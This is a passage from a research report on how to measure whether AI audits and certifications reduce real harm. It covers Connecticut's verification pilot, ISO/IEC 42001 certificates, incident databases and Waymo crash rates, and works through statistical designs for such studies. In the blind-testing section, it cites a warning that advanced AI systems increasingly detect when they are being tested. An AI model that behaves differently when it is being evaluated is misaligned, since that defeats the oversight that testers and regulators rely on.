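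Verification could also increase lawsuits even as injuries fall. *Liability Rules and Standards*, from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, notes that information about how companies manage AI can make cases easier to bring, as well as helping defendants show that they acted responsibly. An IVO's report might reveal that a developer knew about a risk and did little about it.

Other problems would remain even if the evidence rule had no effect. People may sue years after an injury, and many cases settle privately. Someone may never learn that a hiring tool wrongly rejected them. The evidence rule doesn't apply to cases brought by the state, where courts can't consider verification. But officials might still pay less attention to verified companies, as regulators seem to have done with members of the 33/50 program.

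A better evaluation would measure harm directly, and in the same way, at companies inside and outside the pilot. The act requires only participants and IVOs to provide information, so researchers would need other companies' consent, which is best sought before companies know whether they will get a place or a subsidy. Every company applying for either would agree to share its incident records and let researchers contact a random sample of its users, whether or not it got one. Reviewers who don't know which companies are verified would then decide which events count as harm.

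Researchers should start collecting these data before October 2027. The section that creates the pilot takes effect only then, so early collection would depend on companies' goodwill and probably on outside funding. Data from before the program would show whether the two groups started out alike and would make the estimate more precise, though a fair lottery doesn't strictly need them.

### Drawing lots for places

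If more companies apply than the IVOs can assess, someone has to decide who goes first. First come, first served would favor companies with staff ready to fill in the forms, and those companies may also be safer. A lottery is at least as fair and creates a comparison group at no extra cost. The act neither requires nor forbids a lottery, but the department decides what information IVOs must supply in their applications, so it could ask how they would choose which companies to assess first.

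If the department wants to give riskier products a better chance of selection, it can do so without biasing the comparison, as long as researchers analyze companies with different odds separately. Suppose that 40 health care companies compete for 30 places and 60 other companies compete for 20. Suppose also that verification has no effect, and that the health care companies average one incident a year while the others average one every four years.

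| | Health care companies | Other companies | Incidents per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won a place | 30 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Did not win | 10 | 40 | 0.40 |

Comparing all the winners with all the losers makes verification look harmful, because most of the winners are in health care, where incidents are more common. Within each sector, winners and losers have the same number of incidents. Researchers should therefore calculate the effect in each sector and then average the results. If the department considers some products too important to leave to chance, it can admit them outside the lottery and exclude them from the comparison.

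All the IVOs that cover a given risk should share one draw, so that a company that loses can't apply to another IVO. Companies might also get around the lottery by using California's IVOs, especially if Connecticut adopts reciprocity with other states, an option the evaluators must consider. Some losers would then get verified anyway, which would shrink the difference between winners and losers.

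Many companies may also build products on the same AI model. If its developer fixes a flaw to pass verification, all of those companies benefit, including any that lost the draw. When verification applies to the model, researchers should draw lots among developers and treat all the companies using one model as a single unit. This keeps the comparison fair but leaves far fewer independent cases.

Waiting can change behavior too. A company that expects an assessment next year might fix problems early, which would make verification look less effective than it is. It might instead postpone safety work until an IVO tells it what to do, which would make verification look more effective than it is. Researchers could track both groups' safety spending to detect either response.

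There may be no queue, since Fathom acknowledges in its workshop report that industry demand for independent assurance is not yet strong. In that case, the state or a foundation could offer to pay the verification fee for randomly chosen companies (an encouragement design). IVOs should also keep every model's first score, including failing scores, in case enough fall near the pass mark to compare models just above it with models just below.

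### How many companies the evaluation would need

A lottery or a subsidy removes the selection effect, but the groups must also be big enough to distinguish a real reduction in harm from chance. The calculation uses firm-years (one company observed for one year). Let H₀ be the average number of incidents per firm-year among companies without an offer, and H₁ the average among those with one.

If every company in a group has the same underlying risk and incidents happen independently, the variance of a yearly count equals its average. With *n* firm-years in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is then the square root of (H₀ + H₁) ÷ *n*. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. That figure is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for significance, and 0.84, the extra margin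 needed to clear the threshold 80% of the time. Solving for *n* gives:

firm-years per group = 2.8² × (H₀ + H₁) ÷ (H₀ − H₁)²

Suppose unverified companies average 0.5 incidents a year and verification cuts this by 30%, to 0.35. If every company with an offer joins and no other company does, the evaluation needs about 300 firm-years per group (7.84 × 0.85 ÷ 0.15²).

If the offer raises the share of firms that join from zero to only 40%, average incidents in the offered group fall by 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06, to 0.44. The evaluation then needs 7.84 × 0.94 ÷ 0.06², or about 2,050 firm-years per group, nearly seven times as many.

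The number of companies a study needs depends on how long researchers can observe them. IVOs need time to win approval and assess their first models. If they complete the first verifications in July 2028, the evaluators will have six months of data by their deadline, but researchers could collect two and three-quarter years' worth by the end of the pilot.

| Increase in joining caused by the offer | Firm-years per group for a 30% cut | Companies per group, counting to December 2028 | Companies per group, counting to March 2031 | Firm-years per group for a 15% cut |
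|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 300 | 590 | 110 | 1,290 |
| 80 points | 480 | 960 | 170 | 2,050 |
| 40 points | 2,050 | 4,090 | 740 | 8,450 |

The third and fourth columns also assume a 30% cut. A lottery among companies that have already applied might reach the 80-point row, since most winners would go ahead. A subsidy offered to companies that had shown no interest would probably reach 40 points at most.

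Even these numbers are too low if some companies are much riskier than others. Suppose that, without verification, half the companies average 0.1 incidents a year and half average 0.9. The overall average is still 0.5, but chance could put more of the risky companies in one group. If researchers followed each company for three years and every company offered a place joined, they would need about 180 companies per group instead of 100. Data from before the pilot would offset part of this increase, because researchers could compare each company with its own past.

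The subsidy would also be expensive. If 740 companies were offered free verification and 40% accepted, there would be about 300 fees to pay. At $25,000 each, the low end of the cost of an ISO 14001 system and its audit, the fees would total about $7.5 million. State funding for all the institute's work is $550,000 for 2026–27, according to UConn's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026).

The evaluation due in 2028 therefore has little chance of detecting a 30% cut in harm, however well the institute designs it. The institute could use it to report on participation and on how well the measurements are working, and recommend that researchers keep counting until 2031. Companies that lose the draw may not agree to wait that long, since even the South African hospitals were impatient to start. The department could instead hold a new draw each year, admit the losers a year later, and let researchers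 pool the one-year comparisons.

### Counting harms per use

If verification attracts customers, a company's total incidents could rise even as the risk per use falls. Counting incidents per use instead of per company would avoid this problem. It would also keep a few very large companies from dominating the comparison.

The precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many incidents occur, even when the rate is measured over millions of uses. A company with one incident in a million uses still provides only one incident. In the simplest version of the calculation, 300 firm-years per group would produce about 150 incidents without verification and 105 with it.

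Recruiting companies with more incidents would reduce the sample needed. If they averaged 5 incidents a year instead of 0.5, about 30 firm-years per group would be enough under the same assumptions. But differences between companies matter more in such a small sample. If the standard deviation of their underlying incident rates were half the average, a one-year evaluation would need about 62 companies per group.

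A rate can also fall without anyone becoming safer. Suppose a company has two incidents a year in a million medical conversations, then adds a million conversations about restaurant bookings that harm no one. Its rate per conversation halves, but patients face the same risk. Researchers should compare rates within each type of use and report total harm. They would still need to look equally hard for incidents in both groups, because dividing by use can't correct for harms that nobody recorded.

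## ISO/IEC 42001 certificates among companies that deploy AI

Connecticut's pilot does not open until October 2027, but companies already hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. Because these companies earned their certificates on different dates, researchers could compare each one with others that were not yet certified. Finding a trustworthy measure of harm is harder.

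### What the auditor checks

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) counts 38 controls in the standard, grouped under nine objectives. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis, the standard requires companies to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems.

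ISO/IEC 42001 is a process standard, like ISO 14001, whose audits have no proven effect on pollution. It therefore sets no limit on outcomes such as how many loan applicants a bank's model may wrongly reject. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) uses an invented company to show that a company can meet the standard and still have weak assurance. The company conformed on 89.9% of the items assessed, but only 34.3% of those items reached a high level of assurance, mostly because evidence of monitoring and improvement was lacking. Real companies may do better or worse than this example.

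Private certifiers carry out the audits. ISO (2025) published a companion standard for them, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, reproduces many of its rules. A certifier may not advise its clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, or do their internal audits. The certifier first reviews the design of the management system, then checks whether the company follows its own policies and procedures. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit in each of the first two.

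These rules remove some conflicts of interest, but companies still choose their certifier and can object to individual auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would neutrally assign auditors to AI developers, much as the researchers did for polluting plants in Gujarat.

### Who holds certificates, and for which products

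CEPA lists AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. No reliable total exists. NovelVista, which sells training in the standard, gives an industry estimate of about 350 organizations by mid-2026 in *$440M Market Growth, the Rise of ISO/IEC 42001* (2026). *Among the Giants* (2026), a press release on LiveNews.co.nz, puts the number below 400. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives totals for 16 standards, including 676,232 certificates for ISO 14001, but does not give a total for ISO/IEC 42001.

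A certificate may cover only part of a company. AWS's certificate, announced in November 2024, covered four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. KPMG (2026) also describes its Canadian certificate as covering a defined scope. The client proposes the scope, and the certifier must make sure it includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. Companies can add products later, as the advertising-measurement firm IAS did, according to MarTech Series.

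Researchers should record the date each product came under a certificate and count harms by product rather than by company. Certifiers must normally disclose a named client's certification status and scope on request, which would help. Researchers could also compare certified and uncertified products from the same company, which would cancel out anything that affects all of the company's products equally. But a company may certify its best-managed products first, and its staff may apply the same practices to uncertified products.

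### Comparing companies that certify at different dates

An event study measures how outcomes change in the years before and after an event, in this case certification. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) describes a modern version that builds the estimate from many small difference-in-differences comparisons:

1. Group the companies by the year in which they certified.
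2. For each group, measure the change in harm from the last year before certification to a later year. Subtract the change over the same period among companies that were still uncertified in that later year.
3. Line up the results by years since certification and average them.
4. Make similar comparisons for the years before certification. Results near zero make parallel trends more believable.

Suppose better models reduce harmful errors by 1 per 10,000 uses each year at every company. Suppose also that certification prevents 1 more per 10,000 in its first year and 4 in its second, because companies need time to fix the problems they find.

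| Harmful errors per 10,000 uses | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified at the start of 2025 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Certified at the start of 2026 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Never certified | 10 | 9 | 8 |

Comparing certified companies with uncertified ones gives the correct effects. Both groups improve by 2 in their first certified year, while uncertified companies improve by 1, so the effect is −1. Over two years, the early group improves by 6 and the never-certified companies by 2, so the effect is −4.

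Now compare the companies that certified in 2026 with those that had certified a year earlier. Between 2025 and 2026, the newly certified companies improved by 2 and the already certified ones by 4, so certification appears to have *added* 2 errors. The early group was still improving because of its own certification, so its change doesn't show what would have happened without a certificate. If trends are otherwise parallel:

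estimate = effect on newly certified companies − growth in the effect on already certified ones = −1 − (−3) = +2

*Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) calls this a "forbidden comparison". The usual fixed-effects regression, with one constant for each company and one for each year, includes it automatically. If the data contained only the two groups that certified, in equal numbers, the regression would average a valid −1 with the invalid +2 and give +0.5. Adding an equal number of never-certified companies would change the estimate to −1, half the true average of −2 across the certified years.

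Companies that never certify may also be a poor comparison, since they can differ a lot from those that do. Researchers can instead use only companies that certify later, but some of these will already be fixing problems to prepare for their own audits. *{did2s}* (2021) explains that researchers can allow for this preparation by setting the start date earlier. If preparation takes a year, they should measure each company's change from a baseline before that year, and stop using a company for comparison a year before it certifies.

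The mix of companies also changes with time since certification, as *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods* (2024) warns. Suppose certification prevents 2 errors every year at each early adopter and none at late adopters, and the two groups are the same size. If only the early adopters have two years of data, the average effect is 1 fewer error in the first year and 2 fewer in the second. Certification would appear to become more effective over time, even though its effect did not change at any company. Plotting each group separately would reveal the mistake.

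### Companies choose their dates

*An Anatomy of Event Studies* (2024) describes two ways to justify this kind of design. Either the start dates are as good as random once researchers account for recorded traits, or the groups would have followed parallel trends without treatment and did not change much in anticipation of it.

Certification dates are unlikely to be random. Aventra Group, the Malaysian technology company behind the press release, advertises its certificate as a way for clients to skip vendor reviews that last months. A company that certifies to win large customers may launch a new product or hire more engineers at the same time, and either could change how much harm it causes. IQ-EQ, a financial services group, already had certificates for information security and IT services (IQ-EQ, 2025). Companies like it can probably certify sooner, and their controls may have been improving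 anyway.

Certifiers with a waiting list could avoid this problem by randomly assigning audit dates to companies that are ready, as Connecticut could do with places in its pilot.

### Databases that count news

The AI Incident Database describes its contents as "public incidents", not all known incidents. Its initial collection, which long made up most of the database, came largely from the first three pages of Google results for a set of keywords. People now submit cases, mostly from English-language media. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that such data typically reflect reporting behavior more than how often incidents occur.

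According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the automated monitor draws on Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor used the method described in the OECD's *Event Registry data* until November 2024, the month AWS announced its certificate. A change in recorded incidents around that date could therefore come from the new method.

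*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) examines 1,901 incidents and links OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. Anthropic also ranks near the top among private companies. All three have certificates, but they are also famous companies whose products reach huge numbers of people, so a simple count of incidents would make the certificate look harmful even if it were not.

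Difference-in-differences removes a constant gap in fame between certified and uncertified companies, but it doesn't remove the effect of a change in how much attention they get. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone must recognize that AI failed, the information must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition. If half of the cases that reach each filter pass it, one in 16 is recorded.

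Suppose a group of companies causes 1,600 harms a year, and 100 of them become entries. Certification cuts the harms by 20%, to 1,280, but publicity about the certificates attracts reporters, so 70% of cases now pass each of the second and third filters. The recorded share rises to 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 12.25%, and entries rise to 157. If nothing changes at uncertified companies, the study will find that certification increased incidents by 57%.

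Without data on use, a fall in harm per use can look like a rise in harm, even if press attention stays constant. Suppose the certificates attract customers and use grows by half, while harms per use fall by 20%. Total harms then rise from 1,600 to 1,920 and database entries from 100 to 120. The databases don't record how much people use each product, so readers can't tell from them that harm per use fell. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends getting internal audit data from the companies that deploy AI, since public databases lack the denominators needed to calculate rates. Driverless cars are unusual because both their crashes and their miles are recorded.

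One product can also generate many entries in a news database, and slow harms such as emotional dependence seldom produce an event to report, as *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) notes in its study of 1,331 incidents involving children. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* finds that coverage is growing for some themes and declining for others. A certified maker of video generators and an uncertified maker of medical software could therefore have different trends in entries without any difference in safety.

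There is also too little data. In the Connecticut calculation, detecting a 30% reduction from 0.5 incidents per firm per year required about 300 firm-years of data in each group. If a database captures only one in 16 incidents, researchers need 16 times as much data, or about 4,700 firm-years per group. Collecting that from 350 certified organizations would take more than 13 years.

### What the law requires companies to report

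Mandatory reports would depend less on journalists, but in 2026 the law does not require most companies that deploy AI to file them. The EU's AI Act already requires serious-incident reporting for the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks, according to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, who expected the duty to reach high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, in August 2026. The EU has since postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

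California's SB 53 requires developers of the models trained with the most computing power to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. The law doesn't cover a retailer that uses a chatbot or an insurer that uses AI to screen claims.

Once the European reporting duty applies to high-risk systems, researchers will have incident reports on both certified and uncertified companies. They will have none from before the duty began, however, and companies that look harder for incidents will probably report more of them.

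### When better monitoring looks like more harm

A management system should help a company notice its mistakes. This detection effect makes the company's own records especially misleading around the date of certification. Suppose a group of companies causes 1,600 harms a year and finds a quarter of them before certification. Afterwards it finds half, and certification also prevents 160 harms a year. Recorded harms would rise from 400 to 720 a year, even though real harms fell to 1,440.

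| | Real harms | Share found | Recorded harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year before certification | 1,600 | 25% | 400 |
| First year after | 1,440 | 50% | 720 |
| Second year after | 1,280 | 50% | 640 |
| Third year after | 1,120 | 50% | 560 |

Actual harm falls throughout, but if uncertified companies stay at 400 recorded harms, an event study shows increases of 320, 240 and 160. Certification therefore appears to cause a sharp rise in harm that slowly fades.

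The recorded change depends on two ratios:

recorded harms after ÷ before = (real harms after ÷ before) × (share found after ÷ before)

If incidents fall by 20% in the second year but the share found doubles, the number recorded rises to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 times the first year's. If the share found rises by a quarter, for example from 40% to 50%, the number recorded stays the same despite the 20% improvement. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) raises a similar problem with disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, in which the number of incidents depends partly on how much each company invests in detection.

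Researchers could correct for this by estimating the share of harms that the company logs. Outside reviewers could interview a random sample of users, confirm 100 harms, and check how many are in the company's log. If 25 of 100 are logged before certification and 50 of 100 two years after, dividing the logged totals by these shares gives estimates of 400 ÷ 0.25 = 1,600 harms before and 640 ÷ 0.50 = 1,280 after, which matches the true 20% fall.

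This works only if the company is no more likely to find the harms that reviewers find than the ones they miss. Obvious harms will often be on both lists, which makes the log look more complete than it is. If that bias stays the same over time, it doesn't affect the percentage change.

### Studies of AI certification so far

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether ISO/IEC 42001 certification reduces harm. *CORTEX* (2025) cites two studies, from 2024 and 2025, of organizations in health care and logistics that adopted the standard. Both reported gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after adoption, though a company can gain its customers' trust without becoming safer.

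The closest evidence on product quality concerns a framework other than ISO/IEC 42001. For *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald rebuilt the facial emotion recognition system of an interactive art installation and assessed it against a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organization. They improved the system until it met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness, which also made it more accurate. Technical tests revealed problems that a document review could have missed.

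This shows how an assessment can guide improvements, but not how much certification helps an ordinary company, because the researchers assessed their own work on a single system, had no comparison group and did not measure harm to users.

### Measuring harm from outside the company

Blind testing would depend least on how well certified and uncertified companies keep records. Testers could pose as customers, like the undercover patients in Tanzania, or send a hiring tool pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. They would test both groups' products in the same way, starting before certification. People who did not know which products had certificates would judge the results.

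Such tests suit common errors better than rare ones. Detecting a fall from 5% to 4% in the share of bad answers would take about 6,700 test conversations per group, before allowing for differences between companies. Detecting a fall from 1 dangerous answer per 10,000 conversations to 0.8 would take about 3.5 million conversations per group. Testers also can't easily reach internal tools, such as a bank's fraud model. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that advanced AI systems increasingly detect when someone is testing them. A bad answer to a tester harms no one, so researchers would still need evidence that test failures predict harm to real users.

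Complaints to regulators come from people who say a company harmed them, and they cover both certified and uncertified companies. But, as with lawsuits, people can complain only if they know what happened. Certification could also reduce complaints to regulators without reducing harm. Auditors review how certified companies handle complaints, so a company might set up a better complaints desk and resolve cases before they reach a regulator. One incident can also produce many complaints. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* identifies the same problem with the notices that users send to online platforms under EU law.

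Insurance claims are useful for measuring harm because insurers check them before paying and put a cost on each harm, so a serious injury counts for more than a minor error. But they leave out uninsured companies and harms that policies exclude, and some take years to settle. If insurers offered cheaper coverage to certified companies, more of those companies would buy it, and their claims could rise without any increase in harm. Researchers would need to compare claims among companies with similar coverage, including those that never made a claim.

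Failures in blind tests are the best main outcome for a study that starts now, because researchers can begin testing before companies certify and can control how thoroughly they test. Complaints and claims can then help show whether fewer test failures mean fewer injuries and losses.

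## Driverless cars, where crashes and miles are counted

Road crashes are the best-recorded harm that AI systems cause in use. US operators of driverless cars must report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, whether or not they join any voluntary scheme. Waymo, the largest operator, also publishes its miles, so researchers can calculate a crash rate without relying on news reports or complaints. But only a handful of companies operate driverless cars, so few can choose to have an outside body audit them.

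### What operators must report

NHTSA first issued its reporting rules, the Standing General Order, in 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to companies that the agency names. They must report a crash on a public road if the automated driving system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The deadline depends on how serious the crash was:

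- five days if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, led to a tow-away or involved a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- the 15th of the next month if it caused more than $1,000 of property damage, or caused less but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved

A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day. The order runs until April 2028.

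The biggest gap in the crash data is exposure. NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, notes that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* reports that the agency has said a planned rule might require both. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, the written description of the crash, and whether the car was in conditions it was designed for.

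The 2025 amendment also makes it harder to compare years. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial incidents. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), mentions a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. The number of reports from a company could therefore have fallen in mid-2025 without its cars becoming safer. Both versions of the order cover airbag deployments, so counting only those avoids the problem.

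Crash reports miss some harms, such as a patient reaching hospital late because a driverless car blocked the road. *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA gave driverless car companies until the end of the month to present solutions because their vehicles were driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances.

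### A withdrawn federal program and private audits

NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* describes AV STEP, a voluntary national program the agency proposed in January 2025. Participants would have had to provide an independent assessment of their safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a company's cars are safe enough to drive. They would also have sent NHTSA regular reports, according to PolicyRisk's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*, and the agency would have published lists of applicants and participants. Researchers could have used those lists to see which companies joined and which applied without joining.

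NHTSA withdrew the proposal in 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports. NHTSA cited its own reevaluation, public comments and progress on other initiatives. In July it announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to develop performance standards for driverless cars, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

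Companies can still hire private auditors. In December 2024, Waymo (2024) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had reviewed its program for working with emergency services. In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD had also audited its safety case program and its remote assistance program, which helps give its cars contextual information. EVMagz reports that Waymo's safety framework complied with an industry best practice for assessing safety cases and with ISO 15026-2, an international standard for systems and software assurance.

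Like an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, these reviews mainly examine how a company manages safety, so researchers still need outcome data to tell whether the reviews reduce harm. NHTSA complained about blocked ambulances 19 months after Waymo announced the emergency-services review, but the complaint addressed the whole industry and is not evidence that the review failed.

### Fewer crashes than human drivers

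The latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo's own researchers, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*. It covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025. The journal Traffic Injury Prevention has accepted it, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026).

The study accounts for when and where the cars drive. The share of driving done overnight is about four times as high for Waymo as for the average person, and human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m. The researchers used police records and traffic data to calculate human crash rates by county, day and time, then weighted those rates to match Waymo's driving.

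| Crashes per mile | Waymo compared with human drivers | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% lower |
| Airbag deployment | 86% lower | 80% to 93% lower |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% lower |

The weighting raised the human rates by 41–71%. Without it, Waymo's rate of injury crashes would still have been roughly 69–75% lower.

In newer figures covering 271.3 million miles through June 2026, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. The human figure includes a correction for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates people never report to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. Fatal crashes are still too rare for a direct comparison.

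Teoh and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion using different methods. They read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, as Smart Cities Dive reports. Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. By city, the overall rate ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

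This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but it doesn't show how an audit affects crashes. The comparison estimates the effect of replacing a human driver with Waymo's system. To find the effect of an audit, researchers need to know how often Waymo's cars would have crashed without one, and human crash rates don't provide that information. The peer-reviewed data also end two months before Waymo announced the safety case audit. Waymo's cars were already much safer than human drivers by then, so their low crash rate today isn't evidence that the audit worked.

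Waymo's own figures allow a rough before-and-after comparison. They imply about 79 injury crashes in the 127 million miles up to September 2025, and about 104 in the next 144 million. The rate rose from 0.62 to 0.72 per million miles, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in three. The company was also expanding into new areas, and the audit may have prompted improvements before September. The comparison therefore provides almost no evidence about the audit's effect.

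### Comparing operators before and after an audit

A better study would calculate injury and airbag crashes per million driverless miles for each operator, city and month. It would compare the percentage change in these rates at an audited operator with the change over the same months at operators not yet audited, as in an event study of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The "before" period should end when the operator starts preparing for the audit.

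Separating crash rates by city matters because operators keep expanding, and driving more in busy cities can raise an operator's overall crash rate even if its cars are no more dangerous in any one city.

Researchers should not limit the comparison to cars with the same software version. If an audit reveals a flaw and the operator fixes it in the next release, that comparison would remove the benefit they are trying to measure. Version records are still useful for checking whether crashes fell after cars received the fix. Because NHTSA may keep versions confidential, researchers would probably need the operators to share them.

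They would also need monthly miles. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimated Waymo's total for the end of 2025 by drawing a straight line between two milestones, 100 million miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026. Using that method to compare crash rates before and after an audit could be misleading. If the total had grown by the same percentage each month and the audit came four months after the first milestone, the straight line would put too many miles before the audit and too few after it, making an unchanged crash rate appear to rise by 41%.

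*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), an analysis of 2,450 crashes, found other ways that federal crash reports can mislead. Waymo enters "none" as the operator type for a driverless car, while Cruise entered "remote", so searching the 2021–24 data for "none" alone finds 455 Waymo crashes and only one from any other company. Tow-aways are a poor measure of severity because companies may tow a lightly damaged car that can no longer drive itself. In 791 crashes only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was.

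Companies also write the crash descriptions. Jang used an AI model to classify them. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model identified it as such in only 7. An audit might change how a company words its reports, so researchers should rely on recorded facts such as airbag deployment.

Operators that shut down can also distort the comparison. Teoh and colleagues note that Cruise's program closed after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. If unaudited operators with poor safety records disappear from the data, the unaudited group will look safer and the audit will seem less useful than it is.

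### Many crashes but few companies

Waymo has driven enough miles for a precise estimate of its crash rate. Its figures imply about 183 injury crashes through June 2026. If crashes happen independently, the standard error of that count is its square root, about 14, or 7% of the count. The 95% range for Waymo's rate is therefore about 0.58 to 0.78 injury crashes per million miles.

The effect of an audit is much harder to estimate, because each operator's crash rate also changes for reasons of its own, such as a new sensor or a reorganized safety team. If *s* is the typical size of those changes, and each operator has C₁ crashes before the audit and C₂ after it:

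standard error of the audit's effect ≈ √[(s² + 1/C₁ + 1/C₂) × (1/audited operators + 1/unaudited operators)]

Suppose two of four operators volunteer for an audit, each operator averages 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, and *s* is 20%.

| Miles per operator in each period | Crashes per operator in each period | Standard error of one operator's change | Standard error of the audit's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
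| 10 million | 7 | 53% | 57% |
| 100 million | 70 | 17% | 26% |
| 1 billion | 700 | 5% | 21% |
| 10 billion | 7,000 | 2% | 20% |

With more miles, researchers can measure each operator's own change in crashes almost exactly, but their uncertainty about the audit's effect never falls below 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% cut in crashes, researchers would need about 16 audited and 16 unaudited operators, however far the cars drove.

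With so few operators, even the best possible result would be too weak to meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. There are six ways to pick two operators out of four, so if audits did nothing and each pair was equally likely to volunteer, the two audited operators would still improve the most one time in six. With one audited operator out of three, that operator would improve the most by chance one time in three. Breaking the data down by city and month doesn't help, because Waymo's decision to hire TÜV SÜD still counts as one decision.

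### Drawing lots within one operator

A single operator could provide more cases if a lottery decided which of its cities or software releases to audit. The lottery would also prevent the operator from auditing its best-run parts first. But the audited and unaudited parts would still share software, managers and engineers.

If auditors in Phoenix find a flaw in how the cars turn left, the company will presumably fix it in every city. Comparing audited with unaudited cities would then miss the benefit, just as comparing members with non-members does when both learn from a program.

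A lottery among cities would work better for audits of local operations, such as vehicle maintenance or cooperation with the fire department. The operator would have to agree not to apply the findings elsewhere until the comparison ended. Five cities would still be too few, because if the lottery picked two of them, those two would improve the most by chance one time in ten.

Comparing software releases would give a larger sample, but each release builds on the last. A fix that an audit prompts in March will probably remain in April's unaudited release, so comparing the two months would understate the audit's benefit.

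To avoid this, auditors could review a release before launch, and the operator could prepare a corrected version and install it on a random half of its cars in each city, with the original on the rest. Both groups would face the same traffic and weather, so the difference in their crash rates would show the effect of the corrections. But US law requires companies to fix safety defects, so the operator could not leave a dangerous flaw in half its cars, and the trial could test only changes whose benefit was uncertain.

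Small benefits would take a very long time to detect. Under the same assumptions as in the Connecticut calculation, detecting a 20% cut from 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would take about 530 million miles per group. The two groups together would need more than seven times the distance Waymo drove in the nine months to June 2026. Detecting a 50% cut would take about 70 million miles per group, so the two groups together would need roughly the distance Waymo drove in those nine months.

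An audit may also be unable to prevent many of these crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions. In the more serious rear-end crashes in Jang's data, other vehicles hit the driverless car about eight times as often as it hit them. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a crash in which an SUV tried to drive around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck instead.

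Even a successful trial within Waymo would show the effect of audits only at Waymo. A newer operator might have more flaws for an auditor to find, or fewer engineers to fix them.

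## Frontier AI developers and the White House accord

Researchers have too few driverless car companies to study, and the shortage is even worse among frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Six large US companies promised outside audits on the same day, so researchers have almost no other companies to compare them with.

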